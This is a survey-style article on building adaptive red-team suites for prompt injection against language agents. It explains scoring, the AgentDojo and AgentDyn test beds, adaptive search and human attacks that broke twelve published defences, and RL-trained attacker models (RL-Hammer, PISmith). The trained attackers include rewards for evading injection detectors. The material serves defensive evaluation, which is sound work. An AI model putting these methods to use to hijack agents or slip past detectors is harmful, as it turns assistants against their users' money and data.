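# Building and Maintaining Adaptive Red-Team Suites for Language Agents Without Overfitting to One Defender

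## What a red-team suite for agents measures

A language agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a terminal. The model receives both the user's request and the content it looks up as text, so anyone who can write into that content can try to give the agent orders. Prompt injection means planting instructions in what a model reads so that it acts against its user or developer. Injections against agents are mostly "indirect", meaning they sit in third-party content rather than in the user's message.

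A red-team suite is a versioned collection of test cases, attackers, stored attacks, judging rules and budgets. Developers and outside testers use it to measure how often somebody can turn an agent against its user. The result depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. An attacker developed against one model can do far worse, or sometimes better, against the next, so its success rate can be a poor guide to the new model's safety.

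### An assistant with an inbox and a bank account

A user might ask an assistant with access to their email and a payment tool to pay a bill that has just arrived. The assistant searches the inbox, opens the message, reads the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool. Other people wrote nearly everything it reads between the request and the payment. The sender of the bill can put text into the assistant's context, and so can any stranger who emails the same inbox.

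Email is one of several ways to attack an agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, also lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. A successful attack can forward private mail, send money to the wrong person or delete cloud files. These attacks exploit an old weakness in computer security. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agents generally combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input without clearly separating them.

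A tester has to decide how much of this surface the attacker can control. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to tests that put hostile text in the main body of a harmless owner's web page, since no outsider could have written it there, and confines the attacker to the page's advertising banner. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming model trained at OpenAI that can edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, with automatic checks that reject attacks that break the rules. The choice probably affects the score a good deal. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in a simulated Slack workspace, and the paper suggests this is because attackers there control a large share of what the tools return.

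### From one scenario to a success rate

A scenario is one test case, made up of a user task, a place the attacker may write to, an attacker goal and a rule for judging success. For the assistant above, the task is to pay the bill, the place is the body of an incoming email, the goal is a transfer to the attacker's account, and the rule is to check the simulated bank's records for that transfer. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the same setup formally. The agent has a user instruction and some external context, the attacker inserts a text $p$ into the context, and a reward $r(p)$ equals 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise.

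The rule for judging whether an attack worked deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote ordinary code that inspects the state of the simulated environment before and after the run, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as the judge.

The defender is the whole system under attack: the model, any added defences, and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, context and permissions. Two defenders with the same model can still behave quite differently. Li and colleagues found that agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so they added a line to the system message telling the agent to finish every task without asking. That was reasonable for measuring whether agents can complete tasks, but it also removed a point at which a real user might have caught a strange payment.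 Wallace and colleagues similarly note that one of their evaluations ran without OpenAI's system-level protections, so its attack success rates were higher than real attackers would achieve.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Real attackers can often try again, so researchers also report ASR@k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. ASR@k can't be calculated from the average ASR alone, because it also depends on how success rates vary across scenarios. If each attempt in a given scenario succeeds independently with probability $s$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^k$. If every scenario in a suite has $s = 0.1$, the ASR is 10% and ASR@10 is about 65%. If attempts always succeed in a tenth of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest, both are 10%. When CAISI tested five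 attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, so some goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

CAISI's goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom, and an average ASR over these goals doesn't show which ones the attacker reached. A low ASR also means little if the agent no longer does its job. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into fixed program code, let through no attacks but also completed none of the user tasks. (*AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its runs on the same test bed because the defence needs extensive policies for each suite, so the failure to complete any tasks may partly reflect missing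 configuration.) Testers therefore report the ASR together with utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

### Attacks that stay fixed and attacks that adapt

A static attack is fixed in advance and stays the same for every defender. It is typically a template that wraps the attacker's instructions in standard, urgent-sounding text. An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defender through design, search, training or feedback.

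Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute compared existing attacks with new ones on an agent running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. They developed the new attacks on a random subset of user tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

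People wrote those attacks, but a model can also be trained to write them, usually by reinforcement learning. Such a model is called an attacker policy. During training, it receives a scenario and writes several injections for it, for example eight. The harness runs the defender on each, and the judging rule returns a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm, often a variant of GRPO, then adjusts the model's weights so that texts like the successful ones become more probable and texts like the failures less so. After many rounds over many scenarios, the model writes attacks that work more often, without anyone having to understand why a particular wording succeeds.

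All of the learning comes from the contrast within a group of attempts. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, there is nothing to compare. Yin and colleagues give the probability that a group of $K$ attempts contains both outcomes as

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

In a group of eight attempts, if each has a one-in-five chance of success, about five groups in six are useful. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful, so training directly against a very robust defender can fail to make any progress from the outset. Richer feedback is one way to learn more from each attempt. The attacker that OpenAI trained against its browser agent can send a draft attack to a simulator and get back a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders do not have access to these traces.

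### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Two public test beds recur throughout this literature, AgentDojo (2024) and AgentDyn (2026). AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. AgentDyn follows its structure and covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. The daily-life environment includes both email and banking tools, much like the bill-paying assistant. Both test beds create cases by pairing every user task in an environment with every attacker goal ("injection task") for that environment.

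| Test bed | Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| | Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| | Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| | Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| | Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |
| AgentDyn | Shopping | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| | GitHub | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| | Daily Life | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| | Total | 60 | 28 | 560 |

Case counts overstate the number of independent tests. AgentDojo has 629 cases but only 27 attacker goals, so a defender's weakness on one goal can show up in as many as forty cases. Results reported "on AgentDojo" can also come from different versions. CAISI fixed bugs in the scenarios and added goals such as running a program from an untrusted address, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 task combinations, while the original paper has 629. Two ASRs are comparable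 only if they come from the same version.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought defences could pass existing tests too easily. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan after seeing new information, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions in third-party content, so a defence can ignore every instruction it finds there with little effect on its score. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in before checkout. Its tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 and 1.38 in AgentDojo.

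AgentDyn offers better scenarios but not better attacks. It uses AgentDojo's default template and acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest frontier models, so it still needs a better attacker.

### Three different problems called overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting means that a system has fitted quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. Writers on red-teaming use the word for at least three problems that need different remedies.

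An attacker trained against one defender can learn weaknesses specific to that defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without improving the defender alongside it, the attacker worked mainly against the defender it had trained on. Such an attacker has a low attack success rate (ASR) against a new model, which makes that model look safer than it is.

Researchers can also overfit a suite without training anything, by keeping the scenarios or attacks that beat one defender. AgentDojo's default template entered the benchmark because it had worked in preliminary experiments, and most of the follow-up experiments used GPT-4o alone. Such selection mainly distorts comparisons. The defender used for selection looks weak because the testers discarded the cases it survived, while another defender with just as many weaknesses elsewhere scores better.

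Developers may also train a model on the same attacks that later test it. Li and colleagues chose somewhat older models for their main results because they thought the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families had likely been trained on widely used templates, including AgentDojo's. This is a plausible guess about other companies' training data. OpenAI says it trains its browser agent against attacks that its own attacker discovers. That is sensible engineering, but those attacks can no longer serve as an independent test of that agent.

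Training an attacker against more varied defenders may make it less narrow, but does not help when a model has already memorised the test. Testing that model requires attacks it has not seen.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that the defender has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attacker failed within this budget. A different attacker or a larger budget might have succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break the defence and fail. A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve on the same scenarios. Running more cases does not change this. Zero successes in 560 cases is decent evidence that the same attacker would rarely succeed in similar cases, but it is no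 evidence about a different attacker.

Results for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injections, show how much the lower bound on attack success can vary. Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo with the standard template, and 9.0% on AgentDyn. *Learning to Inject* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, reports 21.88% for a trained attacker where templates failed completely. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on AgentDojo with an adapted search. The set-ups differ, so not all of the spread comes from the attackers, but judging this defence by the 1.9% result alone would greatly overestimate its strength.

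Newer models show the same gap. On AgentDojo, the static template scored 0% against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. Attackers trained by Yin and colleagues reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna and 29.9% against Terra. With a single attempt, which is all the template had, they succeeded 41.7% and 10.4% of the time.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, includes a case in which a fixed attack missed a vulnerability. The user asks the agent to open a recipe page that contains a planted request for a $500 transfer. The benchmark's fixed attack failed against both the plain Llama 3.1 8B model and the defended version. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning for 20 epochs beat the plain model but still failed against the defended one. The plain model had therefore been vulnerable all along. Surviving the harder test is some evidence that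 the defended version is more robust, but a stronger attack might still break it.

Successes need checking too, because a recorded success proves a weakness only if the attack really worked. Nasr and colleagues reviewed their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, one apparent success turned out on inspection to be a grading error.

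## Twelve published defences re-tested with adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### The defences and the attackers

The team chose defences of four types. Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted data. Spotlighting marks that data and tells the model not to trust instructions inside it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. RPO (robust prompt optimisation) adds protective text against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Training defences change the model itself. StruQ and Meta SecAlign target injections, and Circuit Breakers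 targets jailbreaks. Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.

The last type relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the tool output probably caused them.

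All the attackers followed the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the promising ones and revising them. They differed in who or what did the proposing:

- The gradient attack used the model's internal derivatives to swap individual tokens. The team ran it only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker had five tries per session, saw the output and a score after each, and updated its weights across 32 sessions per sample.
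- The search attack left the weights alone. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrote earlier attempts in the light of feedback, a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, and a database kept strong candidates of different kinds.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, with shorter attacks scoring higher.

The trained attacker's scoring was a weak point. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This produced a high score but showed little about the defence.

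### Results by type of defence

The team tested eight of the twelve defences on agents, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For the seven that can be added to any model, the table compares AgentDojo's fixed template with the search attack. The last column gives the share of user tasks that the Gemini agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Type | Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: template | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
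|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

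The training defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the static benchmark, but the search attack succeeded almost every time. The trained attacker had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ.

Data Sentinel's result can't be compared with the other success rates, because its test measures whether an attacker can switch a model from one text-classification task to another. The trained attacker did so with over 80% accuracy on both tasks, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel's developers had reported near-zero missed attacks in tests that included some adaptive ones, but those were evidently weaker than the trained attacker's.

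The gap between template and search in the table overstates the effect of adaptation. The template got one attempt, while a scenario counted as broken by the search if any of up to 800 queries succeeded. Repeating the template as often would have been a fairer baseline. Still, the search rarely needed close to 800 queries. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 14 to 46 across defences.

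Some of the defences did reduce the attacks' success. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, though it also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no robustness beyond the undefended model, yet spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini lowered the rate from 75% to 47%, a drop of about 22 scenarios out of 80. Search runs vary a lot, so some of this may be luck, and the team expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

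As a group, people did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares many people with a single run of an algorithm. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Success rates per human submission are much less informative. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions beat the undefended agent and 23.8% beat the same agent with PromptGuard added. This is probably because the two challenges drew different people or different amounts of effort, not because PromptGuard made the agent easier to hijack.

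### Eight agent defences and Google's Gemini

A smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached much the same conclusion some months earlier. It tested eight defences on 100 cases with two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers optimised strings of text to make the agent call the attacker's tool, and added a second objective when they also had to fool a detector. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. A fine-tuned detector from Protect AI caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

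The Llama agent shows a limit of this result. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded against it only 9% of the time, so the optimised strings had to overcome some resistance of the agent's own as well as its defences. Zhan and colleagues compare the optimised attacks with the original attacks on the undefended agent. Comparing them with optimised attacks on that agent would have shown how much work each defence adds for the attacker.

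Google DeepMind's account covers a production model over two generations. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, first attacked Gemini 2.0, then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. To test the new model they replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against the old one. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the attack algorithms afresh against Gemini 2.5, with the goal of stealing a passport number from the conversation:

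| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP grows a tree of candidate attacks and prunes the weak branches. Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search appends random tokens that raise the probability of the attacker's tool call. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still did well on the calendar.

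Comparing 18% with 94.6% would exaggerate the difference, because the replayed prompts covered other tools and the table reports only the best attack from each run. The drop between generations is a somewhat better comparison. Attack success fell by 74 percentage points on the replayed prompts and by an average of 47 when the attacks were rebuilt. The training helped, but less than the replayed attacks suggested.

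Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always improve it. Shi and colleagues also tested eight add-on defences on Gemini 2.0, comparing attacks optimised with each defence in place against attacks carried over from the undefended model. The adapted attacks did worse in 8 of 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give the optimiser a noisy signal without making the model much safer. A warning placed after the untrusted data held the adapted TAP attack to a 10.8% success rate, but they think the warning may be overfitted to their simple one-step attacks.

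### Why a fixed attack set loses value

Defences end up fitted to the attacks that developers have at hand. Nasr and colleagues point out that many developers build known attacks into a defence, for example as training data, and rely on the model to generalise. Wallace and colleagues describe the same problem in adversarial training, where models can overfit to the patterns in a small supply of attacks. This can happen without anyone gaming the benchmark, because a public set of attacks is useful for building defences, and a good score on it means less the more developers use it that way.

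Templates also become less effective over time, even when nobody has tuned a defence to them. In the first table, AgentDojo's template scores 0% against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. All seven add-on defences therefore get a perfect score against it on that model, while the search attack's success rates range from 47% to 81%. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AUTOPI* that as models become more resistant to attack, a static benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its templates are.

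This is a case against using only static attacks. Old attacks are still worth keeping because they take few resources to run and a success exposes a real weakness. Google also found eight combinations in which the carried-over attack beat the adapted one. Shi and colleagues recommend testing with both static and adaptive attacks.

### Attacker knowledge and budgets

An obvious objection is that real attackers don't get this much help. What the attackers were allowed differed considerably between and within the studies:

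| Attacker | Knowledge and feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | The agent's outputs, plus the detector's confidence score where there was a detector | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Nasr and colleagues, trained | The method section of the defence's paper, the outputs and scores based on the model's probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per sample |
| Nasr and colleagues, human | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but no word of any defence | As many attempts as participants chose to make |
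| Zhan and colleagues | Full access to the agent and the defence | A separate optimisation for each case |
| Shi and colleagues | Outputs, plus probabilities for Actor-Critic and Beam Search, but not the user's private data | Roughly 500 to 125,000 queries for the attacks on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 above |

The objection is strongest against Zhan and colleagues, since outsiders don't have the weights of a commercial model. They reply that it is normal in computer security to test a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who knows about a defence will optimise against it, and that assuming otherwise amounts to security through obscurity. Nasr and colleagues want human testers to receive details of every defence in the system.

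Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker the user's task and many attempts, a setting they call deliberately permissive. They don't present their success rates as estimates of real-world risk, because real attackers rarely know so much about their target and risk getting caught with each failed attempt. They accept this setting because it exposes the weaknesses that remain once a model resists most templates.

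The studies also contain some direct evidence about how much the extra help matters. TAP used only the model's outputs, yet it had the highest success rate in all four columns of the Gemini table. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a success rate of 76% without information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Money doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10.

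So the objection is a good reason not to read 90% as the chance that a malicious email will hijack somebody's assistant. Google's tests, for instance, leave out rate limits, monitoring and the other safeguards around the deployed product. But the objection does little to support a claim of near-zero risk, because an attacker can often practise on their own account or on a downloaded copy of an open model, where failures never reach the victim. The finished attack then has to work on someone else's data, which Shi and colleagues tested by scoring attacks on conversations held out of the optimisation. Nasr and colleagues ran a new search for each scenario, so their results are weaker evidence that a finished attack works on new data.

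### The cost of rebuilding every attack

Nasr and colleagues think that testing defences for language models resembles traditional computer security, where experts often write an attack by hand for one target. Such attacks make strong tests but require expert labour. The paper has fourteen authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and different people built the gradient, reinforcement-learning, search and human attacks. Few developers could assemble such a team for each new defence, let alone for each new version of a model. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning is one way to replace some of this labour with computation.

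Tailoring also makes the results hard to compare. The 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from a trained attacker on harmful requests and the 71% for PIGuard from a search on agent tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the two defences. Even with the same search algorithm, results can depend on how closely the attacker studies the defence. MELON's 19-point change came from telling the attacker how the defence worked, and PIGuard might also have looked weaker if it had been studied as closely. The team left out fixed-plan defences such as CaMeL because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Testing fixed-plan defences properly would require different scenarios as well as different attacks.

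*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) uses the same scenarios, attackers and scoring for every defender, but lets the attacker react to each defender's replies. Fair comparisons also need equal budgets. A shared attacker loses some of the strength that comes from studying one defence closely, and its results may still favour the defenders it is bad at attacking.

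## Attackers trained against a single defender: RL-Hammer and PISmith

The same reinforcement-learning program can run against any defender whose failures a judging rule can detect. Two published methods apply this to prompt injection: RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, Meta and the University of Maryland, 2025), and PISmith, from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, Pennsylvania State University, 2026). Both train a small open model to write injections and need only the defender's outputs. Both beat defenders that resist almost all template attacks, but RL-Hammer's attackers usually do far worse on models they weren't trained to attack.

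### How GRPO updates the attacker

Both methods build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attack by comparison with other attacks on the same scenario. The attacker policy writes a group of $K$ injections, and injection $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The result is the injection's advantage, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

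$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Training then raises the probability of injections with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits how much each round can change these probabilities.

Suppose two attacks in a group of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the total for the two successes is equal in magnitude to the total for the six failures. With only one success in the group, the success would get about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

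If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. Standard GRPO also penalises the attacker for drifting from the original model, so the only gradient left from such a group pushes the attacker back towards that model.

When Wen and colleagues trained an attacker with plain GRPO, it reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without special defences. But against the 8B version of Meta SecAlign, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training.

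### Two ways to learn from rare successes

Wen and colleagues found that training against an easy model first and then switching to the robust one failed. An attacker trained against a small Llama model got almost no reward from GPT-4o, even when training continued against GPT-4o. Some attacks from the middle of the easy training did work on a robust model, so the attacker had apparently found useful strategies and then lost them as it overfit.

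RL-Hammer therefore trains against both models from the start, sending each injection to an easy target and a robust one. An injection earns 1 for beating both, $\alpha$ for beating only the robust target, $1-\alpha$ for beating only the easy one, and 0 for beating neither, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that in a group of eight, two injections beat the easy target and none beats the robust one. The rewards now differ, so the attacker can learn. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the two partial successes get the same advantage as before, 1.73. As the attacker improves, some of its injections start to beat the robust target too.

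Wen and colleagues also dropped the penalty for drifting from the original model, because even a small penalty noticeably weakened the attacker. They rewarded only injections in a required format, which stopped the attacker from producing very long, repetitive text.

PISmith trains against the robust target alone. Yin and colleagues think plain GRPO fails there in two ways. First, the attacker repeats the few injections that happen to succeed, so its entropy (how varied its word choices are) collapses before it finds anything that works broadly. Second, even while the attacker is still exploring, failures so outnumber successes that it learns little from the successes.

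Against the first problem, PISmith pays the attacker a bonus for entropy, and pays more when fewer attacks succeed. The bonus switches off above a cap, because too much randomness turns the attacks into nonsense. Against the second, it multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar{r}) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar{r}}{\tau}$$

whenever the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With the default values of $\gamma_{\max} = 5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the multiplier for the group with two successes is 3. Each success then counts 5.20 instead of 1.73, and the failures stay at −0.58.

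The two changes work much better together. In tests against Meta SecAlign 8B, plain GRPO had an average ASR of 5%, the extra weight alone 9%, the entropy bonus alone 57%, and the combination 87%. But too much extra weight lowers the ASR. Raising $\gamma_{\max}$ from 5 to 10 cut it to 20%, which Yin and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a few successes.

*Learning to Inject* takes a third approach, using a separate model to compare each attempt with the best one so far. This lets the algorithm rank failed attempts.

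### Success against the training target

Yin and colleagues trained a PISmith attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, with Meta SecAlign 8B as the defender. They then tested it against the same model on 13 benchmarks, 12 of them new to the attacker. The benchmarks cover question answering, retrieval and long documents. The attacker's goals include planting a phishing link in the answer and making the model fake a server error. TAP, PAIR and the strategy search below have no training phase and refine an attack separately for each case.

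| Attack | Average ASR@1 | Average ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined static templates | 7% | – |
| TAP | 11% | – |
| PAIR | 16% | – |
| Strategy search | 21% | – |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

The attacker clearly learned something that carries over to new tasks. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems reliable enough. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 196 of 200 cases, and the other four erred in the attacker's favor.

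The comparison with RL-Hammer is less reliable. Yin and colleagues trained both methods on the same data and allowed each about 15,000 attacks, whereas the settings in RL-Hammer's own paper (310 goals, eight attacks per goal, 40 passes) come to about 99,000. RL-Hammer might have closed some of the gap with longer training.

The two methods are much closer on InjecAgent, a test set of simulated tool responses in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. These are the single-attempt success rates:

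| Defender | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |

Having some remedy for rare success matters far more here than which remedy is used. PISmith's nine-point lead over RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano is based on about 100 test cases, with no repeated training runs reported, so it is weak evidence that PISmith is the better method.

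AgentDojo is harder, because the agent has many tools and must fill in the right arguments over several steps. A PISmith attacker trained on the office workspace scenarios had an ASR of 62% against GPT-4o-mini but only 24% against GPT-5-nano. Yin and colleagues then added AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios to the training, and the 24% rose to 52%. GPT-5-nano hadn't changed, so much of its apparent robustness came from the attacker's narrow training. (Both figures are probably a little high, since the test included scenarios from the training set.)

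An agent's ability to carry out the attacker's task can limit the attack success rate (ASR). RL-Hammer's ASR on AgentDojo was 51% against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o succeeded only 63% of the time when Wen and colleagues gave it the attacker's instruction as an ordinary user request.

### Transfer to other models

Wen and colleagues tested every RL-Hammer attacker against every model in their study, using 100 InjecAgent cases. In the table, each row is an attacker and each column is a defender. Bold marks the robust models that the attacker trained against. All the attackers also trained against Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target, and the one in the first row trained only against that model.

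| Training target | SecAlign 8B | SecAlign 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| SecAlign 8B | **98%** | 99% | 41% | 11% | 1% | 0% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 70% | 94% | **98%** | 7% | 1% | 0% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 30% | 59% | 5% | **92%** | 0% | 7% | 2% | 4% |
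| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 40% | 63% | 80% | 63% | **29%** | **72%** | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 1% | 46% | 2% | 1% | 0% | **83%** | 36% | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 45% | 89% | 26% | 2% | 0% | 8% | **77%** | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 17% | 97% | 63% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 10% | **92%** |

The seven attackers trained against a robust target had an average ASR of 87% against that target (using GPT-5 for the attacker with two targets) and 26% against models they hadn't trained on. The ASR was below 10% in 23 of these 55 pairings with untrained-on models. The paper's text reports an ASR of at least 80% for RL-Hammer on every target, but its table lists 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

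The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded 72% of the time, while none of the attackers trained on other models succeeded more than 1% of the time against it. A tester who had only those other attackers would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune.

Unmatched attackers can also reverse a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks far safer than Claude 4 Sonnet against the GPT-4o attacker (0% attack success versus 38%), but less safe against the SecAlign 8B attacker (36% versus 11%). When each model faces the attacker trained against it, the rates are close, at 83% and 77%.

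Attacks can transfer very well within a model family. The attacker trained against SecAlign 8B scored 99% against the 70B version. Training against a stronger model also seems to help, but not reliably. The attacker trained against GPT-5 reached 63% against GPT-4o and 6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance probably plays a part too. Wen and colleagues saw runs with different random seeds produce different strategies, so another run against the same target might transfer quite differently.

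Results were similar with added defences. Two trained detectors, from Meta and Protect AI, caught fewer than 20% of an RL-Hammer attacker's injections, while GPT-4o-mini, used as a detector, caught 85%. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading GPT-4o-mini, none of the three detectors caught any injections, and the attack success rate was still 97%.

The PISmith paper has no comparable table because it tests transfer to new tasks but not to new models. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include all four from PISmith, says that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often transfer poorly and typically need tens of thousands of queries to train. It cites the RL-Hammer paper for the claim about transfer, so this isn't independent evidence. Retraining for each new model doesn't always work either. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues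 report 0% success for both methods against two GPT-5.6 models, even when the attackers were trained directly against them.

### Rewards for variety

An attacker that always uses the same technique keeps finding the same weakness. RL-Hammer tends towards this kind of mode collapse, often wrapping every goal in much the same text. When GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of attacks from one attacker, it classified 96% of the pairs as using the same strategy.

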